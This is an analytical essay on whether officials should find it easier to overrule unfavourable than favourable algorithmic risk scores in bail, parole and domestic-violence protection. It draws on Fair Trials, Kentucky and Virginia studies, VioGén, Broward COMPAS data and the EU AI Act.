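Writing reasons for overruling a score takes time and gives other people something to criticise. Needing a supervisor's approval adds a delay, and the officer has to tell a superior who may have helped choose the tool that it is wrong. A log of disagreements takes less time but can be just as uncomfortable. If it shows that one officer departed from the tool 30 times last month while each colleague did so three times, a manager will probably ask that officer why.

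The default outcome, meaning what happens if the official does nothing, also matters because departing from it takes effort. The official has to act to release someone if the software fills in "detain" and waits for confirmation, or to detain someone if the law presumes release.

Blame is the hardest of these to change with a rule. If a released person attacks somebody, a sergeant who followed a low score can point to it in their defence, but one who overruled a high score can't. Officers rarely get into trouble for keeping someone in a cell overnight needlessly, because nobody can show how that person would have behaved if released. But officers can also be blamed when they follow the tool. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green thinks this let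 the chief and the software companies escape responsibility for adopting the tool.

### The rule and the argument for it

Fair Trials proposes an asymmetric rule that adds no burden for overruling an unfavourable score but requires reasons for overruling a favourable one.

For example, if a tool recommends detaining a man, the sergeant could write just "Released on bail, fixed address, no history of absconding" without explaining why the tool was mistaken. If the tool had recommended release but the sergeant detained him, the sergeant would have to explain what outweighed the score.

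The argument for the rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When an official is unsure whether to restrict someone's liberty, the doubt should count in that person's favour.
2. Extra steps deter officials from overruling a score, even in some cases where they have good grounds.
3. So extra steps should apply only to departures that make things worse for the defendant.

The premises don't quite establish the conclusion. They show why nobody should burden officials who want to release someone against a score, but not that it is worth deterring officials who want to detain someone, since some of them will also be right. Fair Trials adds that giving reasons for harsher decisions would guard against improper motives and unconscious bias.

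A duty to give reasons is also easy to meet when the reasons are good. An officer who detains a low-scoring man for threatening a witness can explain that in a sentence, while an officer who merely dislikes the man will struggle to justify detaining him. But why shouldn't an officer who releases a high-scoring man also have to give a reason?

The best argument for making unfavourable scores easier to overrule is that grounds for release are often harder to put into words than grounds for detention. Grounds for detention tend to be events, such as a threat or a missed hearing, while grounds for release are often the absence of threats, of attempts to flee, or of anything in the file that supports the score. "I saw no reason to hold him" looks weak as a written reason for rejecting the tool's advice, although it ought to be enough in a system that presumes release.

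### How much should doubt count?

Fair Trials describes Avon and Somerset's practice as "likely" to be a strong disincentive to overruling scores but doesn't measure the effect. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval among the mechanisms that researchers still need to evaluate. Such requirements probably don't deter everyone, since hotline staff in Allegheny County often departed from faulty scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval.

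Whether the deterrence does harm depends on how well founded the officials' doubts are. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 100 people and the official would prefer to release 30, feeling sure about 10 and only slightly favouring release for the other 20. If overruling requires a form and a signature, the official might complete them for the 10 and detain the 20.

Now suppose that only 5 of those 20 would have committed no new offence if released. Dropping the extra steps would spare 5 people a needless detention, at the price of releasing 15 who go on to offend. That is worthwhile only if one needless detention is more than three times as bad as one mistaken release. More generally, let *q* be the share of the doubtful group who would not offend, *D* the harm of a needless detention and *R* the harm of a mistaken release. Dropping the steps does more good than harm when:

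*q × D > (1 − q) × R*

In practice, *q* is often well above the 25% in this example. In the New Mexico study, 66% of released people with a PSA score of 5 for new arrests had no new arrest or charge. At that rate, dropping the steps would be worthwhile even if a needless detention were only a little more than half as bad as a mistaken release. The 66% is probably too high for everyone with that score, because it leaves out the people whom courts detained. Still, it suggests that officials who doubt a high score will often be right about the person, even if they aren't especially good at predicting behaviour.

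The first premise is a claim about *D* and *R*. The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If *D* were ten times *R*, dropping the steps would be justified whenever *q* exceeded about 9%. But Blackstone was writing about guilt, so his ratio may not apply to a bail judge, who is making a prediction.

### Before and after conviction

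Fair Trials bases the asymmetry on the presumption of innocence, which is an uncertain basis for detention decisions, at least in the United States. In *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), the Supreme Court treated the presumption as a rule about the burden of proof at trial and said it does not determine the rights of people jailed before trial.

The right to liberty supports the rule better. In New Jersey, for instance, the law presumes release for most defendants, and prosecutors who want to detain someone must show by clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would be enough. If the state has to justify detention, it makes little sense to require a special justification from a judge whom the state hasn't persuaded.

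This argument is weaker after conviction. A prisoner who asks for parole is serving a court-imposed sentence, and in many systems has to persuade the board. Someone could reasonably hold that doubt should favour the public at this stage.

The rule can still be defended at this stage on other grounds. Parole boards get blamed when a prisoner offends after release, but almost never for refusing parole to someone who would not have reoffended. If this makes boards too cautious, requiring reasons only when they refuse parole despite a low score would counter that caution. Fairness also supports the rule, because prison staff encourage people to lower their assessed risk by completing courses and staying out of trouble, and someone who does this and is still refused deserves to know why.

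The argument about caution applies only to boards that are too cautious, and some may not be. A board that already released nearly everyone with a low score and many people with high scores would have no excessive caution to correct. But before trial, the rule would be justified even if judges were not overly cautious, because the state would still bear the burden of justifying detention.

### Like cases and unequal leniency

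Suppose two men have the same score and similar records, but one is released by a judge who readily overrules the tool and the other is jailed by a judge who never does. Risk scores appeal partly because they might reduce such differences, and making unfavourable scores easier to overrule could bring them back.

Green describes an old problem for officials who deal with the public, such as judges, police officers and social workers. They have to treat people consistently, which favours rules, and respond to individual circumstances, which favours discretion. More of one usually means less of the other, and no formula gives the right balance.

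Defenders of the asymmetric rule can reply that people with the same score aren't necessarily alike, because the score leaves out facts such as why someone missed a hearing. Treating them differently may be fairer. Criminal law also accepts some unexplained leniency. An American jury can acquit without giving reasons, and prosecutors can't appeal. Few people think lenient juries should have to convict more often to match stricter ones.

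Leniency that favours one group is harder to defend. If 100 black and 100 white defendants had the same unfavourable score, judges who always followed the tool would detain all 200. If judges could overrule the score without explanation, and did so for 20 of the black defendants and 40 of the white defendants, the rule would help 60 people and make nobody worse off. It would also create a gap of 20 percentage points in detention rates between two groups that the tool rated equally. That gap would be difficult to challenge because the judges would not have had to explain their decisions.

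NYU Law (2025) reports that the New York Parole Board's release rate "differs significantly" by race. This is a good reason to check whether the Board departs from high scores more often for white prisoners, though it doesn't prove that it does.

Adding paperwork to every release would be a poor remedy, since it could keep the 80 detained black defendants in jail and send some of the 60 released people back. A court could instead have its software automatically record every departure from the score, along with the defendant's race and the final decision, and publish the totals. This would add no work for judges who wanted to release someone, and it would reveal the racial gap in overruling. If judges overruled scores twice as often for white defendants as for black defendants, the court would need to examine individual cases to find out why.

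### How existing rules divide the burden

Few of the rules and practices that people cite in this debate have the asymmetry Fair Trials wants:

| Rule or practice | Departure towards leniency | Departure towards harshness |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Trials' proposal | No extra step | Give reasons |
| Avon and Somerset Police, as reported | Record and explain | Record and explain |
| New York parole | No reason for the departure | Name the scale and give an individualised reason |
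| New Jersey bail | Explain in the release document | Explain stricter conditions there; a detention order needs its own reasons |
| Chinese courts, as reported | Justify to the court's leadership | Justify to the court's leadership |
| Article 14(4)(d) of the EU's AI Act | Able to overrule | Able to overrule |

Fair Trials took the report about Avon and Somerset from a 2018 study by Lina Dencik and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab. The practice may have changed since then. Wilding and Burgess's later investigation of the force's predictive models, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, draws on hundreds of pages of official documents but doesn't mention a log of disagreements.

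The investigation shows why officers need to feel free to disagree with the model behind the force's Offender Management App. According to the force's audit data from July 2025, the model identified only one in three of the people who went on to offend, and one in four of the people it flagged as likely offenders did not offend.

Bristol City Council's experience gives some support to logging how often staff disagree with a model's scores. Its staff lost confidence in two models, built with the police, that scored children's risk of exploitation. One employee noticed that recent victims of sexual offences had lower scores than burglars. The council and the police apparently kept no record of the decision to stop using the models. A running count of disagreements might have revealed the problem sooner, as it might have with the Dutch probation service's OXREC. Fair Trials' objection is therefore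 stronger against making officers explain their disagreements than against counting them. If the software counted disagreements and managers saw only totals, without names, officers would have much less reason to avoid disagreeing.

New York's parole rule comes closest to the Fair Trials proposal. Under the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Parole release decision-making*, in force since September 2017, the Parole Board must be "guided by" a prisoner's risk and needs scores. If it departs from the scores in refusing release, it must name any scale it departed from and give an individualised reason. The rule imposes no matching duty when the board releases someone with a high score. A neighbouring section, *Post-interview requirements and considerations*, requires detailed reasons for every refusal, so the duty to address the scores is an additional requirement.

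The rule's weakness is that it can be unclear when a decision "departs" from the scores. COMPAS, which the Board uses, reports a band for each scale and doesn't recommend parole or refusal. If a prisoner scores low for violence and high for drug problems, a refusal might depart from the first scale and agree with the second. The judge, Madden, recounts that the Board refused George Hill parole in January 2019, and that Hill asked the court to make the Board either release him or specify every scale from which it was departing.

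The Board could also argue that it hasn't departed from a low score. It might accept that a 60-year-old prisoner is unlikely to reoffend and still refuse parole because of the seriousness of a murder committed decades earlier. NYU Law objects that the Board often refuses people solely or mainly because of their original crime. The duty to explain departures from a risk score can do little about a refusal that isn't based on risk.

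New Jersey's rules are less clear. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release* (2021) requires a court whose order on release or its conditions is "contrary to a recommendation made in a risk assessment" to explain why in the document that authorises the defendant's release. This applies whether the conditions are stricter or more lenient than recommended. But a judge who detains a defendant against the recommendation issues no release document, so the duty, read literally, doesn't cover that decision, although a separate section requires written reasons for detention.

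A tool's recommendation can also contradict its scores, as happened with Hassan Travis in 2017. *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (Rabner, 2018) reports that Travis had no criminal record, had a job and had turned himself in. The PSA gave him the lowest score, 1 out of 6, for both his risk of missing court and his risk of a new arrest. The state's framework for turning scores into recommendations still advised against release because he was charged with first-degree robbery. The robbers had allegedly fired at a victim. The judge detained Travis, partly because of the recommendation.

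The Fair Trials rule would require the judge to explain the decision about Travis if the relevant output is the score, because the judge overruled a favourable one, but not if it is the recommendation, which was unfavourable and which the judge followed. The second reading would let the state avoid the rule by adding a list of charges that trigger a recommendation to detain, so the judge should have to give reasons for detention whenever either output favours release.

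Travis had already pleaded guilty to a lesser robbery charge when the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled, but the court decided the general question anyway. It held that a recommendation against release cannot justify detention by itself if it is based only on the type of offence. The exceptions are murder and crimes that carry a life sentence, for which the statute presumes detention. The ruling made one kind of unfavourable output easier to overrule, because judges now had to consider the person as well as the charge.

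Four years later, legislators partly reversed this for gun crimes. Grant (2022), in *Criminal Justice Reform*, explains that pretrial staff must now recommend against release for certain firearms charges, such as possessing a machine gun, whatever the defendant's scores. If there is probable cause, the judge may treat that recommendation as enough evidence to overcome the presumption of release, unless the defence rebuts it. Prosecutors must still prove the need for detention by clear and convincing evidence.

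China's courts reportedly make departures difficult in both directions. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) describes software that alerts judges when a draft judgment differs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. The judge must then justify the difference to the court's leadership before issuing the judgment. The software compares judgments rather than predicting behaviour, so it isn't a risk score. But it applies the idea of treating like cases alike almost as strictly as possible, and court authorities often decide which cases count as alike.

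China's official policy still leaves the decision to the judge. China Daily's *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector* reports that under guidance from the Supreme People's Court, only judges may make rulings, but courts may use AI results as a reference when supervising judges. In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, reaffirmed that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). Judges could therefore have to explain to their superiors why they rejected the software's suggestion, while still being responsible for the result if they accept it.

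The EU's AI Act does not distinguish between overruling favourable and unfavourable scores. Under Article 14(4)(d), a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to decide not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, as appropriate and proportionate. This duty, which doesn't apply to criminal justice tools until December 2027, concerns what the system allows, so the article does not prevent a police force from requiring an inspector's signature for each departure from a score, or a member state from adopting the Fair Trials rule.

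The same article also requires an extra step from people who want to follow certain outputs, but not from those who want to ignore them. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as live face recognition, until two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt police from this requirement on the ground that two checks would be disproportionate, so the protection may be missing where suspects need it most.

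### VioGén: when the low score is the dangerous one

Spain's police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. Officers answer questions such as whether the attacker used a weapon or showed controlling behaviour, and the tool produces a risk level. Morondo Taramundi describes it as a semi-automated system that also assigns protection to match the risk level. Women with low ratings get less protection than those with high ratings, who may get regular patrols near their homes, a place in a shelter and police monitoring of the man's movements, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

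A high VioGén rating is therefore unfavourable to the man and favourable to the woman. If the Fair Trials rule were meant to protect the suspect, an officer could lower a woman's rating without explanation but would have to give reasons for raising it. Spain reportedly does the opposite and lets officers raise the rating but not lower it. The power to raise it is better documented than the ban on lowering it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* mentions only increases, while The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the police train officers to overrule the tool.

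Spain's reported approach seems right for protective measures. If an officer wrongly raises a rating, the police waste some patrols, but if the officer wrongly leaves it low, the woman may die. An alarm button or a bed in a shelter doesn't restrict the man's liberty, so he can't object that doubt should count in his favour. The asymmetric rule is best understood as a limit on coercion rather than a general preference for defendants. Doubt should count against locking someone up, but it should favour the person in danger when the state is only deciding whom to protect.

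However, protection takes police resources. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that VioGén rates nine or ten women a month as being at "extreme" risk, and each receives round-the-clock police protection until the danger falls. If officers routinely raised ratings to avoid blame, the police might have too few people to guard the women in most danger. A ban on lowering ratings would add to the problem unless officers could promptly reassess a woman when her circumstances changed, for example if the man went to prison.

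So far, there is more reason to worry that officers leave ratings too low. More than 100,000 women had active cases in November 2024, and VioGén rated about 85% of them as facing little risk. AlgorithmWatch and the BBC cite a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases. Agreement alone doesn't prove over-reliance, and the Interior Ministry points out that killings are too rare to predict accurately. Of the 814,000 women who have reported violence since 2007, about 0.03% (roughly 240) were killed after an assessment. But Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* found that, among women whose partners killed them, those without children had systematically received lower scores. As with OXREC, officers who saw one case at a time could hardly have spotted this pattern, however easy it was to raise a rating.

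Some measures protect the woman by restricting the man, such as tracking his movements or detaining him before trial, so their interests conflict. An officer might raise a rating from "medium" to "high" as a precaution, which is sensible when the only result is more patrols. But if a judge later sees "high" in the file when deciding whether to detain the man, the judge could mistake the officer's precaution for the tool's finding. Because officers could raise ratings but not lower them, the ratings that reached judges would also be higher on average than the ones VioGén calculated.

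Judges should therefore see the original rating, any change an officer made and the evidence for it. They should also be free to set a high rating aside when deciding whether to detain the man, without having to explain why the tool was wrong. This need not reduce the woman's protection, because the police can keep her rating high and continue the patrols near her home even if the judge releases him.

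## What happens when officials overrule scores

A 2011 Kentucky statute resembled the part of the asymmetric Fair Trials rule that covers favourable scores. It made release without secured money bail the default for every defendant whom the state's risk tool rated low or moderate risk, and it required judges to give a reason for departing from that default. If having to give reasons restrains harsher decisions, Kentucky's judges should have set money bail for few of these defendants.

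### Kentucky's default of release

Kentucky's judges often overruled the default of releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, a legal organisation, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge followed the default for only 37% of these defendants. Some judges followed it for more than 70%, and others almost never did.

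The share of people who got out before trial was higher, because some people who get money bail pay it and go home. It was 63% before the reform, and full compliance would have raised it to 100%. Instead it rose to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its pre-reform level.

A duty to give reasons therefore looks like a weak restraint, at least where judges have a strong motive to be harsh. Kentucky elects its judges, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that voters punish a judge for releasing someone who offends but may not notice a needless detention. They contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and two successive governors supported reform. New Jersey's jail population dropped sharply after the state introduced a risk tool, but the state changed much else in its bail system at the same time, so the comparison is only suggestive.

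### Recommendations as cover for lenient decisions

The four-point rise in releases understates how much Kentucky's default changed judges' decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, for whom the statute created no such default.

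The two findings are compatible. Suppose judges waived money bail for 20 of every 100 people before the reform and for 30 afterwards. Waivers would have risen by 50%, but 70 people would still face money bail. Some of the extra ten would have paid bail and been released anyway, so the release rate would rise by less than ten percentage points.

Kentucky is an unusually good place to study recommendations because its judges could already see each defendant's risk level before the reform of June 2011. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, 13 points counted as moderate risk and 14 as high. After the reform, judges received a recommendation against money bail for defendants with 13 points but not for those with 14, although the tool rated them almost equally risky. If judges had used the tool only for information, the recommendation should have made no difference, since it added nothing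 to what they knew about the defendant.

The statute also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they were already doing in about 80% of cases. With the other 20% accounted for, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points among people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, although judges could see without a tool that these people were low-risk.

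Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on the tool's recommendation can share the blame with its designers if the person offends. Some judges may also have released people to avoid having to give a reason. The duty to give reasons came in with the same statute and applied to the same defendants, so the two explanations are hard to separate from the results. Either one gives some support to Fair Trials, because both imply that officials respond to how easy or safe it is to depart from a recommendation.

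A similar change followed when US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release recommendations from its own tool. The agency's release rate fell by half, according to a 2024 study by Hausman that Albright cites. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not account for the whole fall.

Albright also found that Kentucky judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Judges had to give reasons for these harsher decisions, so the requirement did not prevent selective overruling. It may have reduced it, but nobody can tell without knowing how the same judges would have behaved without that requirement.

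Kentucky later stopped relying on judges for some bail decisions, all of which they had previously made. Its Administrative Release programme, which ran from 2013 to 2017, applied automatically to eligible defendants (Albright, 2025).

### Virginia: leniency towards the young

In 2002 Virginia introduced a risk tool statewide to identify the quarter of eligible non-violent offenders least likely to reoffend. It covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended prison or jail. For those with low enough scores, the tool recommended diversion, which meant an alternative such as probation or, for some people facing prison, a shorter stay in jail.

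Judges overruled most of these recommendations too. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, while the strictest judges diverted around 20% and the most lenient almost 70%. The pattern continued in 2016, when 58% of low-risk offenders received no alternative sentence (Garrett and Monahan, 2020, *Judging Risk*).

Some of these judges may have agreed with the score. Garrett and Monahan surveyed Virginia's judges and found that a strong majority thought sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account, and a strong majority also said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A judge who believes the score but has no treatment place to offer will still send the person to jail, and a duty to give reasons would not fix that shortage. Other judges rejected the idea of using risk scores at all. One said "I also don't go to psychics"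 after reporting that they paid little attention to the worksheets.

The scores did affect sentences. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that people who scored just low enough to qualify for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who narrowly missed the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges became harsher towards people with high scores, so total incarceration for non-violent offenders stayed the same. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

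Reoffending did not fall, partly because judges overruled high scores for young people. Youth is among the best predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave young defendants high scores. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that the rise would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

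The judges who made these decisions may have known that a 20-year-old was likely to reoffend and still thought prison was the wrong punishment, so reoffending alone does not show that they made a mistake. The Fair Trials rule would make this kind of leniency easier, which would lead to some additional crime. Stevenson and Doleac considered whether prison itself made people more likely to offend, which would have removed the trade-off, but found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

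Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. That gap did grow in the courts where the tool seemed to have most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards high-scoring white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Critics of easier overruling fear this kind of selective leniency, which appeared here without any asymmetric rule for overruling scores.

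Virginia also had a separate tool for sex offenders, which could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range. Yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political protection for lenient sentences they already wanted to pass. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits what Albright found in Kentucky.

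### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city chose well when to overrule scores, which neither state's results show. The city's bail judges saw a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. They often overruled the tool, for people with low scores as well as high ones.

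The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again if released, the judge chose worse than the tool. Because the comparison holds the number of releases equal, it measures whom a judge releases, not how lenient the judge is.

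Nobody knows how the defendants a judge detained would have behaved if released. The city assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could extrapolate from how similar defendants behaved when more lenient judges released them.

In one study, 90% of judges did worse than the scoring tool when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. On average, overruling the tool raised the share of released people who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random the cases in which to overrule it.

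These figures depend on the extrapolation. Without using the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could range from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that every detained person would have behaved well or that every one would have behaved badly. Angelova and colleagues tried several other ways of extrapolating and got similar figures, which is reassuring. But according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered only 62 judges, so the successful 10% is about six people.

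Those few judges were hard to tell apart from the rest. They overruled the tool about as often, for defendants with similar records, and had similar politics and years of experience. They were, however, much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference was in how they used information that the tool didn't have:

| | Judges who beat the tool | Judges who did worse |
|---|---|---|
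| Out-of-state address | Gave it less weight | Gave it too much weight, though it predicted little |
| Aggravating facts noted in the report | Gave them more weight | Gave them too little weight |
| Conditions of release | More often chose treatment or counselling | More often set money bail |
| Factors they called important in a survey | Mental health, drug use and money | Race and other demographic factors |
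| After a different defendant's violent arrest while on release | Reacted less | Detained more low-risk people |

The last row describes a plain error. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a violent crime, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain people with low scores, even though one defendant's arrest is almost no evidence about the next defendant. The share of released people who got into trouble did not detectably change.

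Angelova and colleagues think training might help, for example by teaching judges to consider what a defendant can afford before setting money bail. That is plausible, but they haven't shown that weak judges who learned to look at the same facts as strong judges would use them equally well.

### Officers who recommend harsher treatment

In the same city, a pretrial services officer could recommend overruling the tool before the judge saw the case, but only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. Officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention.

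Those restrictions may explain some of the imbalance. If officers were allowed to overrule the tool mostly in situations involving danger, they had little chance to overrule it in favour of release. In about 8% of all cases they noted that the defendant seemed to threaten the community, which suggests that they were at least looking for danger. Fear of blame could also produce such an imbalance.

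Pretrial officers do similar work to probation officers who write reports for a court, but figures from one city can't show how probation staff behave elsewhere. If the pattern is common, making harsher and more lenient departures equally hard won't produce equal numbers of each. A rule that required reasons only for harsher departures would have applied to almost every override the pretrial officers proposed.

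### What overruling costs: an example from Broward County

Data from Broward County, Florida, can be used to estimate what happens when a judge overrules unfavourable scores. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports outcomes for 3,317 people whom COMPAS scored as medium or high risk for reoffending. Within two years, 2,035 of them had a new arrest that counted as reoffending and 1,282 did not. A judge who released some of these people at random, instead of detaining them all, would therefore free about 1.6 people who were later rearrested for every one who was not.

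That figure is too high because of a mistake in the data. ProPublica collected criminal records up to the end of March 2016, so it could not follow anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. It dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found 998 people who should not have been in the data, all of them reoffenders. Removing them changes the result considerably:

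| People scored medium or high | ProPublica's count | Barenstein's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested within two years | 1,282 | 1,282 |
| Rearrested within two years | 2,035 | 1,412 |
| Total | 3,317 | 2,694 |
| Share rearrested | 61% | 52% |
| Rearrests for each harmless person spared | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The correction doesn't change ProPublica's main finding on race, because false positive rates count only people who did not reoffend, and the mistake didn't affect that group.

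A judge who knows something about the defendants should do better than chance, and one who reacts to irrelevant facts could do worse. Suppose three judges each release 300 of the 2,694 people. The first chooses at random. The second chooses well, and 70% of those released are not rearrested, compared with only 35% for the third, who chooses badly. Both percentages are invented.

| How the judge chooses | Harmless people spared | People later rearrested | Rearrests for each person spared |
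|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 143 | 157 | 1.1 |
| Well | 210 | 90 | 0.4 |
| Badly | 105 | 195 | 1.9 |

Whether these decisions did more good than harm again depends on how bad a needless detention is compared with a rearrest. If the two are equally bad, the judge who chooses well does good, the random judge does slightly more harm than good, and the bad judge does a lot of harm. If a needless detention is twice as bad as a rearrest, even the bad judge does a little good. If it is only half as bad, the judge who chooses well still does more good than harm, but the random judge does more than twice as much harm as good.

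Judges don't need much insight to do better than chance when choosing which scores to overrule. People with high COMPAS scores were more likely to reoffend than people with medium scores, so a judge who overruled only medium scores would do better than one who overruled scores at random, even without knowing anything else about the defendants.

The table also overstates how much crime pretrial detention would prevent. It counts rearrests over two years, but a man held for three months before trial could still be rearrested in month 20. The comparison should include only offences he would have committed during those three months. However, the table may understate the benefit of detention by counting an arrest for shoplifting the same as one for armed robbery, since a single grave crime could outweigh many needless detentions.

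### When a judge only looks wrong

The Broward figures and the mid-Atlantic study both use arrests to measure offending, which can make a judge's sound decisions look wrong. Suppose a judge releases more people from one neighbourhood because the judge thinks heavy policing there has inflated their scores. The same policing will lead to more rearrests after their release, and the judge's decisions will count as errors in the data even if the judge was right about how often these people offend.

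Missed hearings are a less bias-prone measure than arrests, since a court knows who turned up. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed hearings, so biased arrests can't easily explain their findings about judges.

Bail decisions in that city can also fairly be judged by their predictions, because the law there allows bail judges to consider nothing else. Sentencing is different because it involves more than prediction, as Virginia's leniency towards the young shows. The same would be true of a parole board that weighed punishment as well as risk.

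### The accuracy objection to easier overruling

If nine in ten judges do worse than the tool when they overrule it, making overruling easier seems likely to produce more bad decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe similar evidence from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who found that judges released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from outside the courts, including a study in which managers who often overruled a hiring algorithm hired worse employees.

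This is a serious objection. Neither human judgment nor the tool is always better. In Dane County, following every one of the tool's recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Even if the 90% figure holds everywhere, it counts against only part of the Fair Trials rule.

The comparison holds each judge's release rate fixed, so it measures only whether judges release the right people. Making unfavourable scores easier to overrule would also change how many people they release. As the Broward example shows, even a judge with no skill could do good by releasing more people, if needless detention is bad enough compared with a rearrest. The dispute is then mainly about how bad each kind of error is, which measures of accuracy can't settle.

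Some of the worst departures were also the kind Fair Trials wants to discourage. The weaker judges detained low-risk people after an unrelated defendant's violent arrest. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the additional people jailed by stricter judges came from across the whole range of risk, not mainly from the most dangerous. If judges predict worse than the tool, that is a good reason to make them explain why they detained someone with a low score. The accuracy objection therefore supports the half of the rule that deals with favourable scores, although Kentucky's experience suggests that merely requiring reasons won't achieve much.

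The objection is stronger against removing the extra steps for overruling high scores, because that could add weaker decisions to the ones officials already feel sure about. But pressure to follow a high score can also distort decisions. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models an official who treats a recommendation as the default and is reluctant to depart from it, even when the official's own information supports a different decision. An official who follows the recommendation in that situation doesn't use that information.

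Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of missed hearings and new arrests barely changed, so the releases that judges gave up under electoral pressure don't seem to have been especially dangerous.

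This evidence is indirect, because elections put a different kind of pressure on judges than a form or a supervisor's signature does. But it suggests that a court could let judges overrule high scores freely without a large rise in missed hearings or arrests. If the court automatically logged each departure from the scores, it could add the outcomes to the log to check this and tell judges how the people they released had behaved. Judges seldom learn this systematically, and those who do worse than chance have little reason to suspect it.

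## Proving that a safeguard was ignored, and the remedy

A court could use a log of outcomes to find that one of its judges handles risk scores badly. A defendant has a harder task, because an appeal usually concerns one decision, which rarely proves over-reliance. Some people have won new hearings over the use of a risk score by pointing to wrong information or missing reasons, not by proving automation bias.

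### What one decision can prove

The EU AI Act's duty to help officials stay aware of automation bias illustrates the problem of proof, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a state of mind can still be proved, since criminal courts regularly decide what somebody intended. But an official's agreement with a score looks the same whether or not the official thought carefully about it.

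Carelessness shows only over many decisions. The company behind COMPAS expected staff to disagree with its scores in about 10% of cases. If a careful official disagrees at that rate and the cases are unrelated, the chance of agreeing with the score is 90% in any one case, about 35% in ten cases in a row, and about 0.5% in fifty in a row. A single agreement is therefore almost no evidence of carelessness. Fifty in a row would give a court good reason to ask questions, although a run of unusually accurate scores could produce the same record. The court still wouldn't know which of the fifty decisions were wrong.

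Calling a decision biased also implies that an unbiased official might have decided differently, but the law often provides nothing to check this against. Laux and Ruschemeier write that the only way to assess the outcome of one legal procedure is to hold another. In their hiring example, a software company promises that its system will select women at least 80% as often as men. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, it misses the target because it selects women only 75% as often. The employer could still think the process fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't make the company's target binding.

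This difficulty is much smaller when the score contains a factual mistake. Nobody needs to know the correct sentence to see, for example, that the software counted someone else's conviction.

The bias itself is hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier consider rerunning the decision as an experiment, but expect this to cost too much. Psychologists have no standard test for automation bias, and they still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias predicts behaviour. The remaining option is expert evidence from a psychologist, who could review the official's working conditions, what the official had learned about automation bias, and the records of past decisions, including time stamps that might show a lack of attention.

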